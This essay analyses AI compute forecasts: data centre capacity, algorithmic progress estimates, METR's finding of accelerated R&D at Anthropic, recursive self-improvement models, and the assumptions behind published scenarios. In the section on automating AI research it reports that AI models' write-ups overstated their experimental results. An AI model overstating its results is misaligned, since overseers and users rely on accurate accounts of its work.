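A run of 10^27 FLOP would take all of Horinger about six months and Colossus 2 about two weeks. By early 2028 Horinger would have less than 4 per cent of the largest American site's capacity, so the gap is widening. These figures assume that both sites reach 40 per cent of peak speed, which probably favours Huawei, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's.

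The gap is mostly due to a shortage of memory. American export controls restrict what Huawei can buy, and Chinese factories make little high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce chips worth 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its share could stay around 1 per cent until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as the whole domestic supply of 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. More electricity would do little to change this. The last building at Horinger should add 37,000 H100-equivalents and use 135 megawatts, which is less computing per watt than the site has now.

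Chinese companies have other sites, and some can use foreign chips, so Horinger's capacity is not the limit for the whole country. But the time a training run takes depends heavily on who is doing it. In early 2028, a run of 10^28 FLOP could take weeks at one company but nearly three years at Huawei's site. A scenario that specifies only how much computing "AI developers" will have by a certain year omits these differences between developers.

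### How to tell by 2028

The clearest test is the size of the largest site in mid-2028. If the projections hold, at least one site will have 3.5 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, and waiting until the middle of the year allows several months for ordinary delays. If the largest site is still below 2 million then, something will have held back construction, because the largest site's capacity will have less than doubled in two years instead of growing elevenfold, as the trend implied.

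If data centre sites run late, the cause might be a lack of demand, so one also has to look at prices. The cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its *AI scaling* describes demand for the output of AI models as growing much faster than supply. Late sites together with rising rents would mean that customers want more computing than the industry can deliver. If rents were falling instead, it would be more likely that investors had decided to build less.

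How projects fail would show which input is scarce. Finished buildings with power but no chips would suggest a shortage of memory or packaging, while chips in storage awaiting a grid connection would suggest a shortage of electricity. Cancelled orders and lenders asking for higher interest would suggest a shortage of money. Another sign that spending had stopped growing would be a fall in the growth of computing capacity sold, from 2.5 times a year towards roughly 1.35.

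The size of the largest training run would be a worse test, although it is the quantity most forecasts mention. Companies rarely publish it, and a small run may only mean that a company found a better use for its chips.

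## How far better algorithms can replace hardware

Shortages of chips, power or money limit how much computation is available, but better algorithms keep reducing how much a task needs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a task that needs ten times the computation anyone can supply becomes feasible in about two years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it takes about fifteen months. A forecaster who relies on a hardware limit therefore needs to know how fast algorithms are improving, and whether they would keep improving if the hardware stopped growing.

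### How researchers measure better methods

In 2024 a group at Epoch AI led by Anson Ho measured algorithmic progress in language models, as Hernandez and Brown had done for image recognition. The group judged performance by how well the models predicted text, and found that the computation needed to reach a given level had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. This is close to the 3.0 used to identify Bio Anchors' error on algorithms.

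Predicting text is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and any single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) soon becomes too easy to separate the best ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger if the questions are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65, so on an imaginary benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2 they would score 31 and 79 per cent. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

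Part of that gain came from larger training runs, and an estimate of algorithmic progress has to exclude that part. Suppose ten times as much training compute raises capability by 0.5 units, and models trained with the same amount of compute gain 0.4 units a year. A year of better methods then raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(0.4/0.5), or about 6.3. The actual estimate from Ho and colleagues is a factor of about 6 a year. Small errors in either input change the result a lot because both inputs are in the exponent. If ten times the compute raised capability by only 0.4 units, the same yearly gain would imply a factor of 10.

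The newer estimate is about twice the older one partly because benchmark scores reflect improvements that measures of text prediction do not. Figures published by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan in December 2026 and reported by IT之家 show how large the difference can be. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text, measured after the first stage of training, so lower is better. The capability index is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI calculates using Ho and colleagues' method.

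| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well, so a measure based on loss would show no progress between them, even though o1 scores more than 15 points higher on the index. Much of the extra ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. But models such as o1 also do much more computation for each answer, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is a shift to inference compute.

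The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, concern how quickly developers can match an existing capability. Critics object that these figures depend heavily on a few inefficient models. If the first model to reach some score used ten times as much computation as it needed, and methods then improved sixfold in a year, the next model could reach that score with a sixtieth of the computation, and methods would seem to have improved sixtyfold. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. This saving looks greater than it is if nobody counts the computation that went into the large model, and it is possible only because someone else had the hardware to train that model.

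Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that even the lower estimates mix very different things. Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models, but the breakdown is still useful. Leaving aside the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, Byrnes estimates that the core learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Better data has helped a great deal, and so has tuning software to particular chips, though the gains from tuning are limited because no chip can run faster than its peak speed.

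Forecasters can also easily count software tuning twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 per cent of their peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40 per cent because they spend longer waiting for one another. If the company rewrites its software to get back to 60 per cent, Byrnes suspects that Amodei would call this a 1.5-fold gain from algorithms. A forecaster who counts all the chips at 60 per cent of peak speed and then multiplies by Amodei's figure would be counting that gain twice, because the compute budget already includes utilisation.

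Byrnes checks the breakdown against nanochat, a small recent model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning methods 5 and tuning 2.5. The last three multiply to a factor of 100, or about 1.9 per year.

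| What the estimate counts | Gain per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core learning methods since 2018 (Byrnes) | about 1.3 times | 26 years |
| Everything except hardware, at GPT-2's level (Byrnes) | about 1.9 times | 10 or 11 years |
| Predicting text (Epoch AI, 2024) | about 3 times | 6 years |
| Benchmark scores (Ho and colleagues) | about 6 times | 4 years |
| Matching an existing capability | 16 to 60 times | about 2 years |

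Which row to use depends on the forecast. The rate in the last row may suit a prediction that a small company will catch up with the leading models of 2026, but it is wrong for predicting when the leaders will do something new. None of the rows guarantees another thousandfold gain, and all come from years when hardware was growing fast.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Larger training runs may have produced some of the measured progress in algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025). By Byrnes' account, they found that five of the smaller ones together reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 1.5. The large gains came from the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and from a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text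 used to train it. Both changes matter more as training runs get larger.

A simple formula for such a gain is

gain = m × (C / C₀)^s

where m is the gain at some starting scale C₀, C is the training compute, and s measures how strongly the gain depends on scale. Byrnes imagines that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold between the training runs of 2018 and those of 2025. If those runs grew 100,000-fold, s is 0.2. Epoch AI's 2024 method would then report algorithmic progress of about 39 per cent a year, even if nobody had changed the algorithm since 2018.

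With s = 0.2, effective compute rises as C^1.2. A developer with the same methods as a rival but a tenth of the hardware then has only a sixteenth of the rival's effective compute. Huawei's Horinger site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, but by this formula it would have about 4 per cent of the effective compute.

A halt in hardware growth would slow measured algorithmic progress too. While training runs grow 3.6 times a year, the increase in scale multiplies the yearly gain by 3.6^0.2, or about 1.3. Without it, a measured rate of 3 would fall to about 2.3, and a thousandfold gain would take about eight years instead of six. The value of s used here, 0.2, comes from an imaginary example, and many improvements don't depend on scale. Byrnes also points out that Gundlach and colleagues explain all of the progress that Epoch AI measured while leaving out improvements that surely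 contributed, such as those that let models handle long texts, so some of their numbers must be a little too high. Still, if they are even roughly right, a scenario in which hardware stops growing must also assume slower algorithmic progress.

### A faster pace inside Anthropic

The latest evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's capability index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 is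 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Earlier in the year, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump in ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

If points on the index rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace means squaring the yearly growth factor. At the industry rates that Epoch AI measured, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, with hardware supplying a factor of 3.6 and methods a factor of about 3. Squaring 10.7 gives about 114, so if hardware still supplies 3.6, methods must now supply about 32. If the pace rose 1.3 times, METR's lower figure, methods would supply about 6, and if it tripled, about 340.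 That range is too wide to count as a measurement, and the industry's rates may not fit Anthropic. But anyone who accepts METR's central estimate should doubt a forecast that still assumes methods supply a factor of 3 a year.

Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP also suggests that better algorithms can replace some hardware. IT之家 adds that many took far less. According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Most of those later models evidently stayed below 10^26 FLOP while their abilities rose. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent capability growth.

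Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss as a speed limit for the whole industry. Kaplan objected that reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without changing the loss. Based on the table above, such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Outsiders can check little of METR's case. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said details of what is driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

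The figure also covers a limited kind of ability, because the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. However, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, METR says that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects and that some growth rates have risen further. METR's researchers had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute, so they had no earlier forecast of acceleration to defend.

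Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in public data, on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that this growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Expanding reinforcement learning tenfold enlarges a training run by only 9 per cent if it starts at 1 per cent of the run, but makes the run 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. This is a good reason to expect part of the recent gain to be temporary, though METR saw no slowdown at Anthropic by October.

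### Whether research runs short of computation

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but hardware may still have played a part. Anthropic's researchers use Claude as an assistant and test new methods by training experimental models, both of which use chips. Kaplan attributes most recent progress to algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The argument against software-driven progress is that even millions of AI researchers in a laboratory would soon all be waiting for experiments to finish.

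Economists would describe the problem with a production function, a formula for the output that given inputs can produce. A common one is

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is research output, L is research labour (human or AI) and K is computation for experiments, all relative to today. The halves mean that both inputs start out equally important. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If computation becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more labour for each unit of computation. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(L × K).

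Now suppose that AI multiplies the labour while computation stays fixed:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 2 times the labour | With 12 times | With 100 times | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 30 | none |

If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling that only more computation can raise, however many AI researchers there are. If σ is 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Small increases in labour have almost the same effect whether σ is below, at or above 1, so the early stages of automation are little help in predicting whether output will eventually hit a ceiling.

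Informal polls of Anthropic's staff suggest that the company might fit the first row of this table, though METR treats them as very weak evidence. Staff with access to its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Twelve times the labour and twice the pace would fit that row quite well, and would mean that experiments are already a severe bottleneck. But staff answered the polls with little effort, and a person who works faster on some tasks doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

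Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts instead from Anthropic's report that its staff now merge eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa infers that coding tools alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if researchers spent half their time on coding and still do, the simplest version of the formula gives √8, or about 2.8 times. This assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. If labour has grown only 2.8 times, even σ = 2 gives an output of only 1.8. A doubling would then suggest that computation for experiments also grew, or that it matters less than it does in the formula.

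The same doubling is therefore consistent with either a severe bottleneck or almost none, depending on which productivity figure is right. Kwa's calculation also uses an elasticity of substitution, but between coding and a researcher's other work. Past growth is a poor guide to σ because laboratories have mostly added researchers and chips together. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or ideas would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It is not confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

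The size of experiments matters as much as their number, because small tests will miss a method that helps only at large scale. For example, Byrnes thinks the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text took so long partly because finding the mistake required many huge training runs, and partly because the mistake did little harm until runs were that large. If every useful experiment had to match the leading model in size, a laboratory whose computing power grew fourfold a year while its models grew 3.6-fold could run only about 11 per cent more experiments each year.

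Smaller models ease this shortage. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which at 40 per cent of peak speed could supply about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A developer that gave half of that capacity to research could run about a hundred full-size experiments a year if its models took 10^26 FLOP to train, but only one if they took 10^28 FLOP. This may partly explain why METR found no shortage at Anthropic, and it may give companies a reason to keep their models small when they could train larger ones.

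AI models doing research can also fail for lack of good ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so they weren't inventing it. A larger budget might have helped a bit, though extra experiments help less when a researcher misjudges the results. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that Claude speeds up research mainly as an assistant and not yet by working alone.

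### When better AI speeds up research

If AI does more of the research, each improvement in AI may help to produce the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this with a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic:

reproduction number = χ × a / h

Here a is how much a gain in AI ability raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and gets into the next model, and h is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If the expression is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development, but if it is below 1, the improvement's effects die away.

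In Burtsev's main example, h = 2 / (1 − x), where x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. If χ × a stays at 3, the reproduction number starts at 1.5, falls to 1 when x reaches one-third, and is 0.75 at x = 0.5, where Burtsev places AGI for illustration. Self-amplifying progress in AI research would then end before AGI, unless someone found a new approach that moved the limit.

Fast progress alone doesn't show that the number is above 1. Anthropic's doubled pace could be a single large boost from AI assistants, which can be tested by checking whether each new model raises the pace by more than the last. Measuring one company isn't enough either, because laboratories also gain from each other's improvements. If two laboratories each have a number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined number is 1.1, so progress amplifies itself across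 the pair even though it wouldn't in either laboratory alone.

In Burtsev's basic model, more computation makes research faster but leaves the reproduction number unchanged, because it speeds up the helpful feedback and the growing difficulty equally. It also can't speed up the amplification without limit, because each new model takes time to build and a small improvement can grow in each round by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5 and a round takes six months, the improvement can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year, however many chips the laboratory has.

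Burtsev adds physical headroom as a separate limit. A shortage of infrastructure can restrict the capability developers can deploy, without directly changing the reproduction number. This separation seems too strict, because Burtsev also says that a lack of experimental capacity can lower χ as research speeds up. If AI assistants propose ten times as many ideas and the chips can test only five times as many, half the ideas go untested. If that halved χ, the reproduction number in the example would drop from 1.5 to 0.75, and the shortage of chips would have stopped the self-amplification. For a laboratory with an elasticity well below 1, this could happen long before it reached any limit on the size of its largest training run.

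## How to state and test a computing assumption in a forecast

A prediction that AI will do some job by 2030 combines several guesses, about chips, electricity, methods and the difficulty of the job. If the forecaster publishes only the conclusion, nobody can tell afterwards which guess was wrong. The rule about realistic energy, hardware and algorithms becomes usable once a forecast includes six things:

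1. the task, described precisely enough that people would agree on whether an AI had done it
2. the compute requirement, and the method it assumes
3. the actor who will supply the computing power
4. the date
5. the actor's compute budget for the task
6. the gain the forecaster expects from better algorithms in the meantime

"Superintelligence" is usually too vague a task to test, but Genewein and colleagues suggest a specific minimum. The system they describe would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Nobody could run that comparison exactly, but the description at least excludes a system that is only as good as one excellent scientist.

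An actor who still has to find the method needs several times as much computation as the final training run uses. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research computing costs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At that ratio, a developer that needs a final run of 10^27 FLOP should plan for at least 4 × 10^27 FLOP in total.

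The actor's computing budget is easy to get wrong because companies rent computing power from one another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore counts what each developer uses rather than what it owns. According to Epoch AI, Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but their leading AI laboratories may use less than half of that. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of all those sold.

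Even the choice of unit can make a forecast wrong. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but a chip running an AI model is often limited by how fast it can get data from memory. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who used arithmetic capacity to predict the number of agents would have been too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year.

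Each quantity then needs a low, a central and a high value. Varying the quantities one at a time shows which affects the forecast most, and varying them together shows the forecast's full range. Each assumption should also come with an observation that could prove it wrong before the forecast date. For example, if a forecast for 2030 assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, then by the end of 2028 somebody should be able to match the best models of late 2026 with a ninth of the computation. For hardware, one can check whether the power of the largest site is still doubling every ten months.

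### Working out how hard a technology is

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a similar discipline for predictions about what happens after AI automates its own research. Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, has argued that a huge population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop, within a year or two, spacecraft that approach the speed of light or machines that build things molecule by molecule. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did all the research. But the rest of the argument assumes that a shortage of able workers is the main thing holding these technologies back, and hardly anyone has estimated how hard they are to build. Assuming enough AI workers can make anything look possible, just as assuming enough computing power can.

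The proposal, published in July 2026, has three steps. The first is to choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onwards. The second is to set assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, what machinery they control and how much computing power each needs. The third is to estimate how long those workers would take, or what resources they would use. Anyone who doubts the assumptions can change them and repeat the estimate.

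Engineers have done the first and last steps before, under the name of exploratory engineering, which means working out a detailed design for something that nobody can build yet. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation is

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

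Escaping the Earth's gravity takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and other losses. Hydrogen burning in oxygen produces an exhaust of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so a rocket using it must weigh about 12 times as much fuelled as empty. With gunpowder, whose exhaust reaches roughly 1 kilometre per second, it must weigh about 73,000 times as much. People could use the rocket equation to work out that liquid fuel was the better choice decades before anyone could build the engine. The same calculation ruled out gunpowder but not every solid fuel, and rockets with better solid fuels have since reached orbit.

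Arthur C. Clarke described the geostationary communications satellite about 19 years before one was launched. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays above the same spot, and three of them can relay signals to nearly the whole world. Clarke got the orbit right but imagined crewed space stations.

Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples because they succeeded, and says the record might look much worse if we could see all the failures. Without them, we can't estimate how often such a calculation turns out to be right. The examples are also of little help in predicting timing. Tsiolkovsky could calculate what a rocket needed, but he couldn't have worked out from the equation that it would take 41 years. Epoch AI accepts this, and says the work is more about finding a plausible route than predicting a date.

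The nearest recent example with explicit AI assumptions is the physicist Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with plentiful robot labour. He found that it could double in size within weeks. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. It then pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. A reader who thinks the robot would do only a third as much useful work can see at once that payback would take eighteen weeks. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but are of very little help in judging how likely it is.

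Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by proposing to model something weaker. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could develop molecular machines within a few years, then a billion cleverer AIs could too, whatever their methods. But if the billion experts would fail, cleverer AIs might still succeed, and the estimate shows only how much cleverer they would have to be, or in what way. To show that no AI could do it, one would need to show that a physical limit prevents it or that the AI would have too little evidence, as with the falling apple.

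### A billion AI workers

Two of Epoch AI's illustrations, a population of a billion AIs and a worker that needs one H100 chip, combine into a scenario that is easy to check. The electricity it needs is

power = workers × chips per worker × watts per chip × overhead

At 700 watts each, the chips alone need 700 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.5 to account for cooling and other overhead, which brings the total to 1,750 gigawatts.

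With the same factor, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power, so the billion workers would need 58 times as much. (Dividing 700 gigawatts by 30 gives only 23, but the 30 includes the overhead and the 700 doesn't.) The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). That is an average of about 3,260 gigawatts over the year's 8,760 hours, so the workers would use more than half of the world's electricity.

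Building power stations at the usual pace would not close this gap quickly. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that world demand grew by 849 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the workers would need about 18 years of such growth. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the IEA's forecast of roughly 1,100 terawatt-hours of growth a year until 2030. At that rate, the workers would need 14 years of growth, if nobody else used any of the extra supply.

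A smaller workforce or more efficient workers could fit. Ostrovsky estimates that American AI data centres could reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites a projection by the research institute RAND of up to 327 gigawatts for AI worldwide in 2030.

| Power available | Workers, at one H100 each | Efficiency gain needed for a billion |
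| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 GW (all AI chips sold by the end of 2025) | 17 million | 58 times |
| 100 GW (American AI data centres around 2030) | 57 million | 18 times |
| 327 GW (high projection for the world in 2030) | 190 million | 5 times |
| 3,260 GW (all electricity used in 2025) | 1.9 billion | none |

Better chips alone would take about 11 years to provide an 18-fold gain at the measured pace of a doubling every 2.7 years, or until 2033 counting from the H100's release in 2022. If better algorithms also cut the computation per worker to a third each year, they could provide the whole gain less than three years after such a worker first exists. But this assumes employers want the same worker at a lower cost. So far, Ostrovsky notes, dramatic growth in model size has outweighed the savings.

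Electricity would cost only about $1,500 a year per worker at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A billion chips at the H100's 2023 price of $30,000 would cost $30 trillion, more than a quarter of the world's yearly output. But $30,000 would be a low price for a chip that does a skilled person's job, so the main limit would probably be how fast companies can build rather than whether the investment pays.

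If robots could double the power supply in weeks, as in Binder's calculation, that limit would be much weaker. Going from 30 to 1,750 gigawatts would take fewer than six doublings, or less than half a year at four weeks each. But the robots and their factories would first have to be built with today's electricity and industry. A billion such workers by 2030 therefore looks unrealistic without a large gain in efficiency or an industrial boom that has already begun. Tens of millions look possible if the planned data centres open.

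### How three published scenarios state their assumptions

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, so effective compute grows ten-billion-fold in a decade. Ten billion copies of an AI could then run for every copy that can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

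In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) asks how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality could exist by 2050. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides the hardware figures behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly superintelligent by the end of 2027.

| | Genewein and colleagues | Shiller | Dean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
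| Computing supply | Effective compute grows 10 times a year | Five scenarios, from 10^23 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s in 2050 | 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 |
| Actor | The world | The world, with 0.001 to 10 per cent for digital minds | One leading company, with 15 to 20 per cent |
| Requirement per AI | None | 1.4 × 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s | Models of 2 to 10 trillion parameters |
| Algorithmic gain | 3 times a year | No growth rate | Very large, taken from the scenario |
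| Electricity | No figure | 1 per cent of world supply, without cooling, as a rough cap | 62 GW in 2027 |

Extending the first set of growth rates for ten years produces impossible totals. Investment would grow about 9,500-fold. Five American companies already spend close to a trillion dollars a year, so their spending alone would reach some 80 times the world's present output. Genewein and colleagues list many bottlenecks and physical limits, including Landauer's, but don't quantify them. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular feat is possible.

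They also give a version without growing investment, which is more useful because it doesn't require impossible sums of money. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This still assumes ten more years of algorithmic progress, and Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AIs might need much more computation.

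Shiller's method is simpler to take apart:

number of minds = world computing power × share given to minds / computing power per mind

For 2030, the five supply scenarios differ by a factor of 14. The computing power per mind differs by a factor of about 700, depending on whether the benchmark is a human brain or a language model with 7 billion parameters. The share differs by a factor of 10,000. Combining the extreme values gives a range of 780 to 76 billion minds. Better forecasts of chip production would narrow that range only slightly.

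Shiller nevertheless concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, and this seems right for the uses the report considers. A separate estimate, based on what people might want, has a median of 4.8 million minds in 2030. Even if each needed as much computing power as a brain, they would take less than 1 per cent of the supply in the middle scenario. The treatment of electricity is weaker. Shiller uses 1 per cent of the world's electricity as a rough cap, but the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would already use nearly that much at full power. The most optimistic scenario would need more electricity than the world uses now, even if conventional chips reached the 200-fold efficiency ceiling.

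Dean's forecast is the most specific, so one can already check some of it. It put the world's stock at 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, close to the roughly 20 million that companies had sold. But it put the chips' power demand at 15 gigawatts, half of Epoch AI's estimate. If the watts per chip stay twice as high as Dean assumed, his forecast of 62 gigawatts for 2027 should be about 120.

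The computing power needed per AI worker is far harder to check. Dean projects that by late 2027 the leading company will use 1 million H100-equivalents to run 600,000 AI researchers, each producing 430 tokens a second, or roughly 30 times human thinking speed. That works out to about 19 human-speed workers per H100-equivalent, compared with one in Epoch AI's illustration. At that rate, a billion such workers would need only about 30 gigawatts by Dean's power figures, instead of 1,750. Most of the difference comes from assuming that a model with 2 trillion parameters will be a superintelligent researcher by then.

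Dean labels the sections on chip production and distribution as informed forecasts and the section on how the company divides its computing power as a best guess. This is good practice, although the labels are not quite consistent. The section on AI researchers is also labeled "informed", but the introduction explains that that section's results depend heavily on the rapid progress in the scenario. Citing the number of AI researchers as evidence for AI 2027 would therefore be circular.

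### When a precise limit misleads

A simple formula shows how much an uncertain requirement matters. Suppose the estimates of budget and requirement are independent and their errors follow a bell curve when measured in factors of ten. Then

chance that the task is feasible = Φ((b − r) / √(s² + u²))

where b and r are the base-10 logarithms of the central estimates for budget and requirement, s and u are their standard errors in factors of ten, and Φ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the value in brackets.

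If a forecaster estimates a budget of 10^27 FLOP, with a standard error of 0.3 in log10 units (about a factor of two), and treats a requirement of 10^28 FLOP as exact, the chance that the task is feasible is about 1 in 2,300. If the requirement has a standard error of 2 in the same units (a factor of 100), which is modest compared with the range in Bio Anchors, the chance is 31 per cent. Halving the error in the budget then changes that chance by less than one percentage point. A careful study of chips and power stations can therefore make a forecast look much more certain while barely reducing its uncertainty.

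Detailed calculations also contain slips that readers may miss. Shiller estimates that a language model with 405 billion parameters needs 8 × 10^14 FLOP to process 100 tokens, but the report's own rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token gives a tenth of that. Dean's summary has a million AI researchers each producing 500 words a second, which comes to about two and a half times the total output in the detailed table. Neither slip matters much next to the other uncertainties, but both figures look exact when quoted alone.

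A range for each input doesn't cover the possibility that the whole calculation rests on the wrong method. A forecast can give that possibility its own probability, as Cotra did. Suppose a model gives a 1 in 2,300 chance of some achievement, but its author sees a 5 per cent chance that a different method will make the model irrelevant, in which case they would put the chance of the achievement at 30 per cent. The overall chance is then about 1.5 per cent, some 35 times higher than the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the author's guess about the unknown method. Someone designing a safeguard might still plan for the possibility of such a method.
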